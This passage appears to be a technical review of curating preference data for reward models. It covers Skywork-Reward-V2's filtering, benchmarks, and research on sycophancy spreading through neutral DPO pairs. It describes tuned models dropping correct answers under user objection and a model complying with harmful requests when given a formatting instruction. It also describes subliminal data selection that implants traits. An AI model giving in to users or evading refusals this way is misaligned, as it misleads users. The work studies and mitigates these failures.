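2. For each gold pair, take the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the correct winner. If $p$ is at most 0.5, retrieve eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Otherwise retrieve $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A probability of 0.6 brings in four pairs and 0.95 brings in one.
3. Have a group of language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model's repeated verdicts are combined first, then the results across models.

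The second stage used no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair if this model agreed with its label and either the best first-stage reward model or the language model judges did too. They only had to run the judges on pairs where the best first-stage model disagreed with the label, which saved many calls.

The table compares the main 8B model with the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The two PPE tests come from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024).

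| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Best earlier model | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Constructed pairs, checked by hand | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, AI judges and people | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by people | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys and program tests | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings, checked by people | 70.5 | 86.4 |
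| RM-Bench | Small errors inserted on purpose | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult problems | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | | 73.8 | 85.8 |

Leakage from a related model can't be the main explanation for the gain on RMB, because the gains on human votes and on answer keys are similar in size. Leakage could still account for part of the RMB gain, since the Skywork judges included GPT-4o.

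### What each part of the curation added

The benchmark table doesn't show that filtering caused the improvement, because the new model was also trained on far more data. The ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, are more useful, and Liu and colleagues ran several on an early version with 16 million pairs.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs made the reward model no better than the seed model, which was trained only on the small starting set. A reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open model. In a separate test, pooling nearly all the popular public preference sets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single set.

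Liu and colleagues then compared ways of curating the same kind of data in the first round. Filtering with language model judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which they acknowledge could be random variation. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples raised the average by 0.9 points over using the judges without them.

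"Human curation" here means much more than asking people which response they like:

| What the annotators had | Average | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different subset of pairs in each condition. Before annotation, reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation is indistinguishable from no gain. Most of the benefit came from the tools and instructions.

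Not every ablation stopped after one round. An appendix follows the reward model through all eight rounds, including a version in which reward-model checks and language model judges filtered the pairs without human examples:

| Curation | Seed model | After round 4 | After round 8 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 2.2 |
| Judges and reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 3.2 |
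| Human-guided | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 8.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe a gap of eight to nine points between human-guided and automatic curation, but in that comparison only the human-guided version used flipped pairs. When neither uses them, the gap is 4.8 points, and part of that comes from training directly on the gold pairs rather than from better AI labels.

The automatic version may also have benefited indirectly from human labels, because it used pairs that the main pipeline had chosen by checking the reward model against those labels. A fully synthetic pipeline would have to find the reward model's weak spots some other way.

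### Testing the second-stage filter

In another appendix test, people checked samples of the pairs that the second-stage filter had kept or flipped. If the filter works, they should agree with the original label on kept pairs and with the reversed label on flipped ones.

| Reward models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork 27B | 72% | 61% |
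| Earlier Skywork 8B and 27B together | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Adding a second public reward model didn't help, probably because the two were trained on similar data. The gold model alone did almost as well as the final combination, so the human labels it was trained on seem to matter more than the number of filters.

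If these rates held for the whole collection, with 26 million pairs kept and the other 14 million flipped, people would agree with only about 59% of the original labels. That would help explain why uncurated data added so little. This estimate is rough because the samples may not represent the full collection. Liu and colleagues also tested only the labels and did not train a separate reward model on each filter's output. They give no sample sizes.

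### What this means for fully synthetic pipelines

The results suggest that agreement filtering gives a fully synthetic pipeline a modest gain, and that some of the budget should go to human labels. In a planning example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs $0.50 and a first-stage AI label $0.05, so 50,000 human labels would cost $25,000. The $0.50 looks too low if annotators have to search for facts and run code. But even a few thousand careful labels would serve as an independent test set, and some could go into the judges' prompts as examples.

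The human signal can also come from users instead of annotators. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback that users gave in ordinary conversations with AI systems, without human-labelled pairs. Its 4B and 8B models matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. Because this feedback still came from people, the result is little evidence about whether AI judges can do without human information.

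The weak result for AI judges may also be out of date. The early rounds, including the one in which judges alone gained 0.1 points, used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Later rounds added stronger models, some with web search, but Liu and colleagues did not run automatic curation at scale with the best reasoning models of the time because of the cost.

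The models used for annotation were already strong judges where answers can be checked. A judge combining all of them scored 89.6 on PPE Correctness and 87.8 on JudgeBench, compared with 83.4 and 80.0 for the main 8B reward model. On PPE Preference, the combined judge scored lower than the reward model, 75.7 to 77.3. Newer judges might therefore replace human labels for mathematics and code sooner than for questions of taste.

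Recent work with other judges is inconclusive. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, on examples generated by DeepSeek-V3. Training on all the examples worked better than the usual practice of discarding those whose verdict contradicts the human label. The examples with contradicting verdicts may still have taught useful reasoning, so the result may not apply to a reward model that only outputs a score. None of these 2026 works uses current judges to repeat the Skywork comparison of AI and human curation.

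### What the benchmarks measure

The original RewardBench is a poor guide to small improvements among strong reward models. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on it and the older Starling-RM-34B scores 80.8, but Starling has the higher average on the other six benchmarks (61.5 versus 60.1). More generally, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 sometimes improved the other scores and sometimes lowered them.

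One likely reason is how the benchmark's wrong answers are made. Frick and colleagues point out that a deliberately damaged response can differ from the mistakes a policy makes in training. Also, 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent.

RewardBench 2 is harder. In most of its domains, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A separate domain tests ties: for "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. This domain is useful for checking whether a filter has made the reward model's score gaps too wide. Developers should check how each domain was labelled, though, because the factuality labels come from agreement between two AI judges.

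*RM-Bench* (2024) is useful for testing filters meant to reduce shortcuts, because in its hard setting the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The 70B model in the earlier table scored 80.0 when the styles matched and 54.0 in the hard setting, while the main Skywork model scored 95.0 and 86.5.

PPE tests reward models separately on human preference and correctness. The preference part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The correctness part has 32 responses from the same model to each prompt, checked by an answer key or program test. A filter that favours confident, polished answers could raise the preference score while lowering the correctness score, and an average of the two could hide the drop.

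RMGAP tests whether a reward model scores responses according to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li created four responses in different styles, then wrote a separate request to suit each one. The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 69.97% on RMGAP pairs and the Llama version scored 67.99%, although the Qwen3 version was 6.5 points behind on the seven-benchmark average. This reversal is a reason not to choose a filter by one average. However, RMGAP's prompts and responses are synthetic, and Zhou and Li did not check whether its scores predict the quality of a tuned policy.

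A good report lists the label source beside each score, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does in its overview of benchmarks and training data.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. That response is then checked against an answer key or by a person. This is a stronger test than accuracy on pairs because one badly overrated response among the N is enough to make the reward model choose wrongly.

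Suppose half of a policy's responses are wrong, and 4% of the wrong ones contain something that the reward model scores very highly. These flawed responses make up 2% of all responses. They can lower accuracy by at most 4 points on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But when the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the chance that at least one of the 32 has this flaw is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, so it will pick a wrong answer on nearly half the prompts.

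Frick and colleagues plot the quality of the chosen answer as the number of candidates, N, rises from 1 to 32. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. On a set of programming problems, the curves for many reward models rose and then fell. Comparing these curves for the filtered and random-control models would show whether the filter removed this decline or only improved easy comparisons.

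Some benchmarks predict best-of-N results well. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses from the same policy on seven evaluations. The models' best-of-N results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* also reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores had larger best-of-N gains on mathematics and code.

On RMGAP, the best scalar reward model was right on 69.97% of pairs but chose the right response out of four only 49.16% of the time.

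### Training a policy

Training a policy against the reward model is the most direct test, but it also takes the most compute. It can expose weaknesses that testing on a fixed set of responses misses, because training shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to build preference sets from the same 128,000 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tuned a copy of that model on each set with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users. The best policy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the untuned model. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against the untuned model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untuned model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

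RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. For example, Skywork's earlier 27B model scored about six points higher on RewardBench than the InternLM2 7B reward model, but it produced a policy rated 1173, compared with 1204 for InternLM2's. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, and the overall correlation between PPE and the policy ratings was 0.77. With only nine reward models, a 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, so the best one may predict less well on new data than it did here.

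A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the policy ratings better than its average score did, possibly because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. A filter that raises the average by 1 point but lowers the safety or coding score by 5 may therefore do more harm than good.

Liu and colleagues went beyond DPO and trained policies with reinforcement learning. The last two columns below average four tests of chat and instruction-following.

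| Reward model | RewardBench | Seven-benchmark average | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The seven-benchmark average ranks the four reward models in the same order as both sets of policies trained with them. RewardBench wrongly ranks the earlier 27B model above the new 4B one. The earlier 8B model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, but training with it made the Llama policy worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. All four policy tests rely on AI judges, so preference leakage could account for some of the gains.

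Other experiments found a weaker link. *RewardBench 2* tuned Tülu 3 8B with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different lines of models, or when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts. A mismatched reward model can still help, as Skywork's 4B model was built on Qwen3 and improved the Llama policy by 5 points. But a mismatch can hide the effect of a filter, so the reward model and policy should normally share a starting point.

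*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar failure when reward scores served as training labels. The main Skywork 8B model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than Qwen3 235B, but in early experiments, labelling responses with Skywork's scores made the tuned models significantly worse. The researchers therefore used Qwen as the judge.

For most filters, it makes sense to compare accuracy on independently labelled pairs first, then best-of-N selection, and to train policies only if the filtered model still beats the random control. The policy runs need their own seeds and the same settings for both reward models. If the policies perform equally well, the filter may still have made the reward model better at choosing among finished responses, where differences in accuracy more reliably lead to differences in results.

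## Unwanted traits that pair-by-pair filters miss

Most of the filters described so far check one pair at a time, or a few pairs that share a prompt. A dataset can pass all of them and still produce a behaviour in the tuned model that no single pair displays. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) documented such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that tuning on Olmo 3's preference data made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

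### How a trait can hide in a dataset

Suppose the chosen response in every pair is shifted towards some trait by 0.02 units, while ordinary differences between two responses have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The chosen response then shows more of the trait in only 51% of pairs, so reading a single pair doesn't reveal the shift. Over 100,000 pairs, the shifts add up to 2,000 units, while the random differences add up to only about 316 in either direction. Training accumulates small shifts in much the same way.

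Whether a filter can remove the trait depends on how the signal is spread across pairs. The table compares two imaginary datasets of 260,000 pairs, one with the signal concentrated in a few pairs and the other with it spread thinly across many. The filter removes 60,000 pairs from each dataset, including 90% of the pairs with a strong signal in the first.

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
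| Pairs that carry the signal | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| Signal in each | 1 | 0.02 |
| Total before filtering | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| Total after filtering | 500 | 4,000 |

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that training on a well-chosen subset of ordinary preference pairs can make a model act as if it had received an instruction that appears nowhere in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on such a subset strengthens the intended trait more than DPO on a random one. The researchers picked those pairs to produce the trait, whereas in Olmo 3 the trait was unintended.

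### From 12% to 32%

Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy with two-turn conversations. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The user then objects without offering another answer, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections and 1,000 questions. All 49 models answered these questions correctly in the first turn, so differences in knowledge can't explain differences in the rate.

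Olmo 3 7B gave in to objections 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO, and 33% after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the objection. After DPO, it was 0% for one of the 11 objections and 92% for another.

Blank and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the two main parts of Olmo 3's preference data. The strong-over-weak pairs (Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B) raised the rate to 38%, and the judged pairs raised it to 21%.

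Blank and colleagues found the same pattern with Tülu 3 8B. DPO on its original judged data lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When they kept the prompts but regenerated the responses with the two Qwen3 models, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

### Why the generators' own habits matter

With one fixed pair of generators, as noted earlier, a model can reduce its loss by learning to tell the two apart. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected generators write response $y$ to a given prompt. For two responses, one from each generator, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

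$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward that best fits the labels is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. It favors any trait that is more common in the chosen generator's responses than in the rejected generator's, whether or not anyone wanted that trait.

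Blank and colleagues approximated this reward with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two generators' sycophancy rates. Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. The approximation assumes a lot about how well the habit carries over from one kind of text to another, because the formula describes responses to the training prompts, and almost none of those prompts contain a user's objection.

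To test the idea, they regenerated the responses using pairs of generators, drawn from nine in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, and trained 15 new models. The log-ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the tuned models' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of these pairs, with log-ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own rates | Log-ratio | Rate after DPO |
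|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.12 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 0.62 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.54 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.23 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2%, 44.9% | −0.62 | 5.1% |
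| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.12 | 0.6% |

The first and last rows are the most direct test because they use the same two generators and differ only in their labels. With the original labels, the tuned model gave in 35% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its appendix. With the labels reversed, it gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 12% before tuning, so the prompts alone can't be the cause. But reversing the labels also trains the model to prefer the weaker generator's answers, so it isn't a remedy. MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many replies contained no readable answer.

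The correlation depends heavily on one small model. The appendix lists 16 generator pairs, including the original one, and six of them involve Qwen3 0.6B. R² falls to about 0.18 over the other ten. The log-ratio separates the extreme cases well but is a poor predictor for ordinary pairs.

Model size could also explain the result, because the larger generator is often the more sycophantic one. The table has two exceptions. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B, and preferring the 7B model's responses raised the sycophancy rate, as the log-ratio predicts. Qwen3 4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3 14B, but the log-ratio predicts the wrong direction for that pair. This may be a weak test because the two Qwen3 rates are close, but size or some related difference could be part of the cause.

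This transfer also differs from the better-known cases of "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another model. Anthropic found that subliminal learning did not happen reliably when the two models had different base models, but here Qwen and Llama generators affected an Olmo model.

### Other losses, and reward models

Blank and colleagues tried six other losses in place of DPO, each of which contrasts a good response with a bad one. All six produced rates between 32% and 45%, although the model with the highest rate gave no readable answer in almost half its second turns. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%, so most of the increase depends on the contrast between responses.

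They did not train a reward model, so the following is still a prediction. The derivation above applies to reward models as well as to DPO, so a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs should also learn to reward the chosen generator's habits. A policy trained against that reward model could then acquire them.

### What a careful reader would find

The first check is to search the data for examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of Olmo 3's pairs, or 10,000, are multi-turn conversations. A keyword search found 257 of these in which the user may be correcting the model, and an AI rater judged that 11 of the 257 concerned facts. In none of the 11 did the chosen response give in to a wrong objection. The user had usually asked the model to add something it had missed, and both responses did so.

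The model might instead have learned a more general preference for agreement. To check, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each response endorsed the user's stated or implied view, without telling it which response was chosen. The last column covers pairs in which exactly one response agreed with the user.

| User's view | Pairs | Agreement, chosen | Agreement, rejected | Agreeing response was chosen |
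|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,650 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 5,616 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 49.6% |
| False | 8,788 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 10.6% |

The labels look excellent on this evidence because they favour agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. A developer who filtered these pairs for sycophancy would find little to remove, and might expect DPO on them to reduce it.

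### Probe-based attribution

Blank and colleagues then tried two methods that look for influential pairs without relying on what a reader can see. The first comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Its method compares what changed in the model with what differs within each training pair:

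1. Find prompts to which the model responds differently before and after DPO.
2. Run both responses through the model and average its internal activations over the tokens of each. Subtract the earlier response's average from the later one's, then average the result over all the prompts. This gives a behaviour vector.
3. For each training pair, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen one's.
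4. Rank the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the behaviour vector, remove the top of the list and retrain.

Suppose the behaviour vector is (1, 0). A pair in which one response complies with a harmful request and the other refuses might have the difference (0.9, 0.3), whose cosine with the behaviour vector is 0.95. A coding pair with the difference (0.05, 1) has a cosine of only 0.05. The first kind of pair is easy to find by ranking. But if every pair in the dataset is of the second kind, the top-ranked pairs hardly differ from the rest, and removing them leaves most of the signal in the dataset.

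Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the rate of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse, but a weaker probe could also have contributed. The original method runs both responses through the model as it was before DPO. The sycophancy paper's formula instead takes the later response's activations from the model after DPO, so the behaviour vector may also contain unrelated changes from training.

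### Logit-linear selection

The second method, from Aden-Ali and colleagues, doesn't need a behaviour vector. Logit-linear selection starts with a system prompt $s$ (a standing instruction to the model) that describes the trait. It then measures how much this prompt changes the log-probability of each response:

$$w = \frac{\big[\log\pi(y_c\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi(y_r\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]}{|y_c|+|y_r|}$$

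If the system prompt raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 0.5, and the two responses have 300 tokens in total, the pair's weight is (2 − 0.5)/300 = 0.005. Training on a pair with a high weight should push the model in roughly the same direction as the system prompt does.

The choice of system prompt matters. Telling the model that it was "extremely sycophantic" hardly affected how often it changed its answers. Blank and colleagues tested 12 alternatives and chose one that told the model to yield to social pressure. On a separate set of questions, that prompt raised the rate of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6%.

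They then trained one model on the 25,000 strong-over-weak pairs with the highest weights and another on 25,000 random ones. With Olmo 3's training settings, the two models were equally sycophantic. With the settings Aden-Ali and colleagues had used, the sycophancy rate was less than three points higher for the selected pairs than for the random ones. The same method did produce a clearly more sycophantic model from Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, so it can detect a sycophancy signal that is much stronger in some pairs than in others.

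Removing the 25,000 selected pairs from the training set didn't help either, but that test is less informative. Random subsets of the strong-over-weak data show how little a removal of that size could achieve:

| Random pairs used for DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

With 75,000 of these pairs, the rate is already about as high as in the released DPO model, which trained on roughly 260,000 pairs of all kinds. The rate also rose as the model got better at ranking its training pairs. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy by training on far fewer pairs, but would probably lose much of what DPO was meant to teach.

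### Where the same probe worked

Goodfire developed its probe on an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor when the request had no such instruction, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

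The probe's highest-ranked pairs plainly showed the problem. Their prompts asked for crude or explicit material, often with detailed instructions on style, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire tried three remedies and retrained the model each time:

| Remedy | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
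| Flip the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 generators | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably hurt the model's school mathematics or instruction following, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Flipping the labels instead lowered the mathematics score slightly. Flipping probably worked better than deletion because so many of the flagged labels rewarded the wrong response, which is when flipping makes sense.

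Once the probe was built, ranking the pairs cost about $30 in compute, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The judge and the gradient-based method did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs, so a judge is still reasonable for a first look.

Refusal also stands out in supervised fine-tuning. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a low-cost version of Olmo 3's reasoning model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours. For most of them, deleting the 10% of examples that a probe, a judge or a gradient method ranked highest worked no better than deleting 10% at random, but refusal was the exception. Even removing every bold marker from the training data didn't make the model use bold text less often. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* likewise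 reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

Rosser and Lee suggest that a filter can also fail because the model may already have the behaviour as part of a general assistant persona, in which case almost any assistant-like training brings it out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced many of the same behaviours. Latent habits may contribute to Olmo 3's sycophancy too, but they can't fully explain it, because reversing the labels nearly eliminated it.

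### Sycophancy in human preference data

Human preferences can also reward agreement, but the signal is easier to see there. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three sets of human comparisons. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response validated the user more than the other response did, and subtracted the share in which it validated the user less. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values.

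Much of this preference for validation is harmless because it appears where the user is right, but the exceptions vary by dataset. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing such groups of pairs separately and reweighting them before training.

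That remedy suits a visible preference, but the same audit would have missed the problem in Olmo 3, where a response that agreed with the user was chosen only 34% of the time when the other response didn't agree. The human study measured preferences without training models on them, so it doesn't show which kind of signal produces more sycophancy.

### How far the result reaches

Blank and colleagues tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, come from the Allen Institute for AI and share much of their design. Results may differ for larger models or other developers' data.

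The test of sycophancy is also narrow. It uses fairly easy factual questions, and since every first answer is correct, any change of answer counts as sycophancy. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that defers to the user from one that becomes less confident when challenged.

In an appendix, Blank and colleagues tried six more objections that each named a particular wrong answer. Olmo 3 gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so DPO could not have raised the rate much. Qwen3 0.6B gave in more often than Qwen3 32B (59% against 54%), although it gave in less often on the main test. Which of the two gives in more often therefore depends on how the user objects.

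Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's data and ran several other sycophancy benchmarks. The model already scored high before DPO, which changed its scores only slightly. The safest reading is that Olmo 3's preference data makes models give up correct answers more easily, not that it makes them more sycophantic in every sense.

### Auditing the generators and the trained model

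The cheapest precaution is to run a few trait tests on each candidate generator before it writes any responses. For a pool of generators, Blank and colleagues average the rates, weighted by how many responses each model contributed:

$$s_C = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chosen responses from generator $i$, and $s_i$ is that generator's own rate. The same formula over the rejected responses gives $s_R$. A large ratio between the chosen and rejected values is a warning sign, but a small ratio does not rule out a problem because the correlation among ordinary pairs is weak.

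Blank and colleagues suggest choosing generators for the chosen and rejected responses that have similar rates of the trait, most realistically by having a judge select from a large pool. Mixing judged pairs with strong-over-weak pairs also dilutes the trait. Olmo 3's full dataset, which is about half of each, produced a rate of 32%, between the 21% and 38% that its two parts produced separately. Matching generators on one trait could remove useful contrast, so benchmark scores need checking too.

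Judges can also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's incidental preference for harsh or rude answers passed to the model it was scoring, although the words themselves never appeared in the scored text. The model's choices shifted by at most about one percentage point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness produced slightly more inappropriate agreement than one whose instructions played them down. Neither experiment used preference pairs, but trait tests take little enough effort to run on the judge too.

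Statistics over the whole dataset can suggest which traits to test. Bhalla and colleagues broke the model's activations into interpretable features and compared how often each group of features appeared in chosen and rejected responses. For Olmo 3's data, these differences predicted the effects of DPO more accurately across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) than for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). They correctly predicted that DPO would make the model comply with more harmful requests. The analysis also identified a small cluster of physics prompts with flattering answers, but adjusting training to counter it did not reliably reduce the flattery.

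The tuned model still has to be tested against the checkpoint from just before preference tuning. This doesn't need many conversations. With 200 for each checkpoint, a rise from 12% to 32% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The objections should vary in wording, and some should name a wrong answer. The equivalent test for a reward model is to score two replies to a mistaken objection, one that keeps the correct answer and one that abandons it, and count how often the second scores higher.

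If a trait has grown, it makes sense to rank the training pairs with a probe and read the top 50. If those pairs visibly show the behaviour, removing them is worth trying, alongside a control run that removes the same number of pairs at random. If they look ordinary, or removing them does no better than the control, the developer should regenerate part of the data with different generators.
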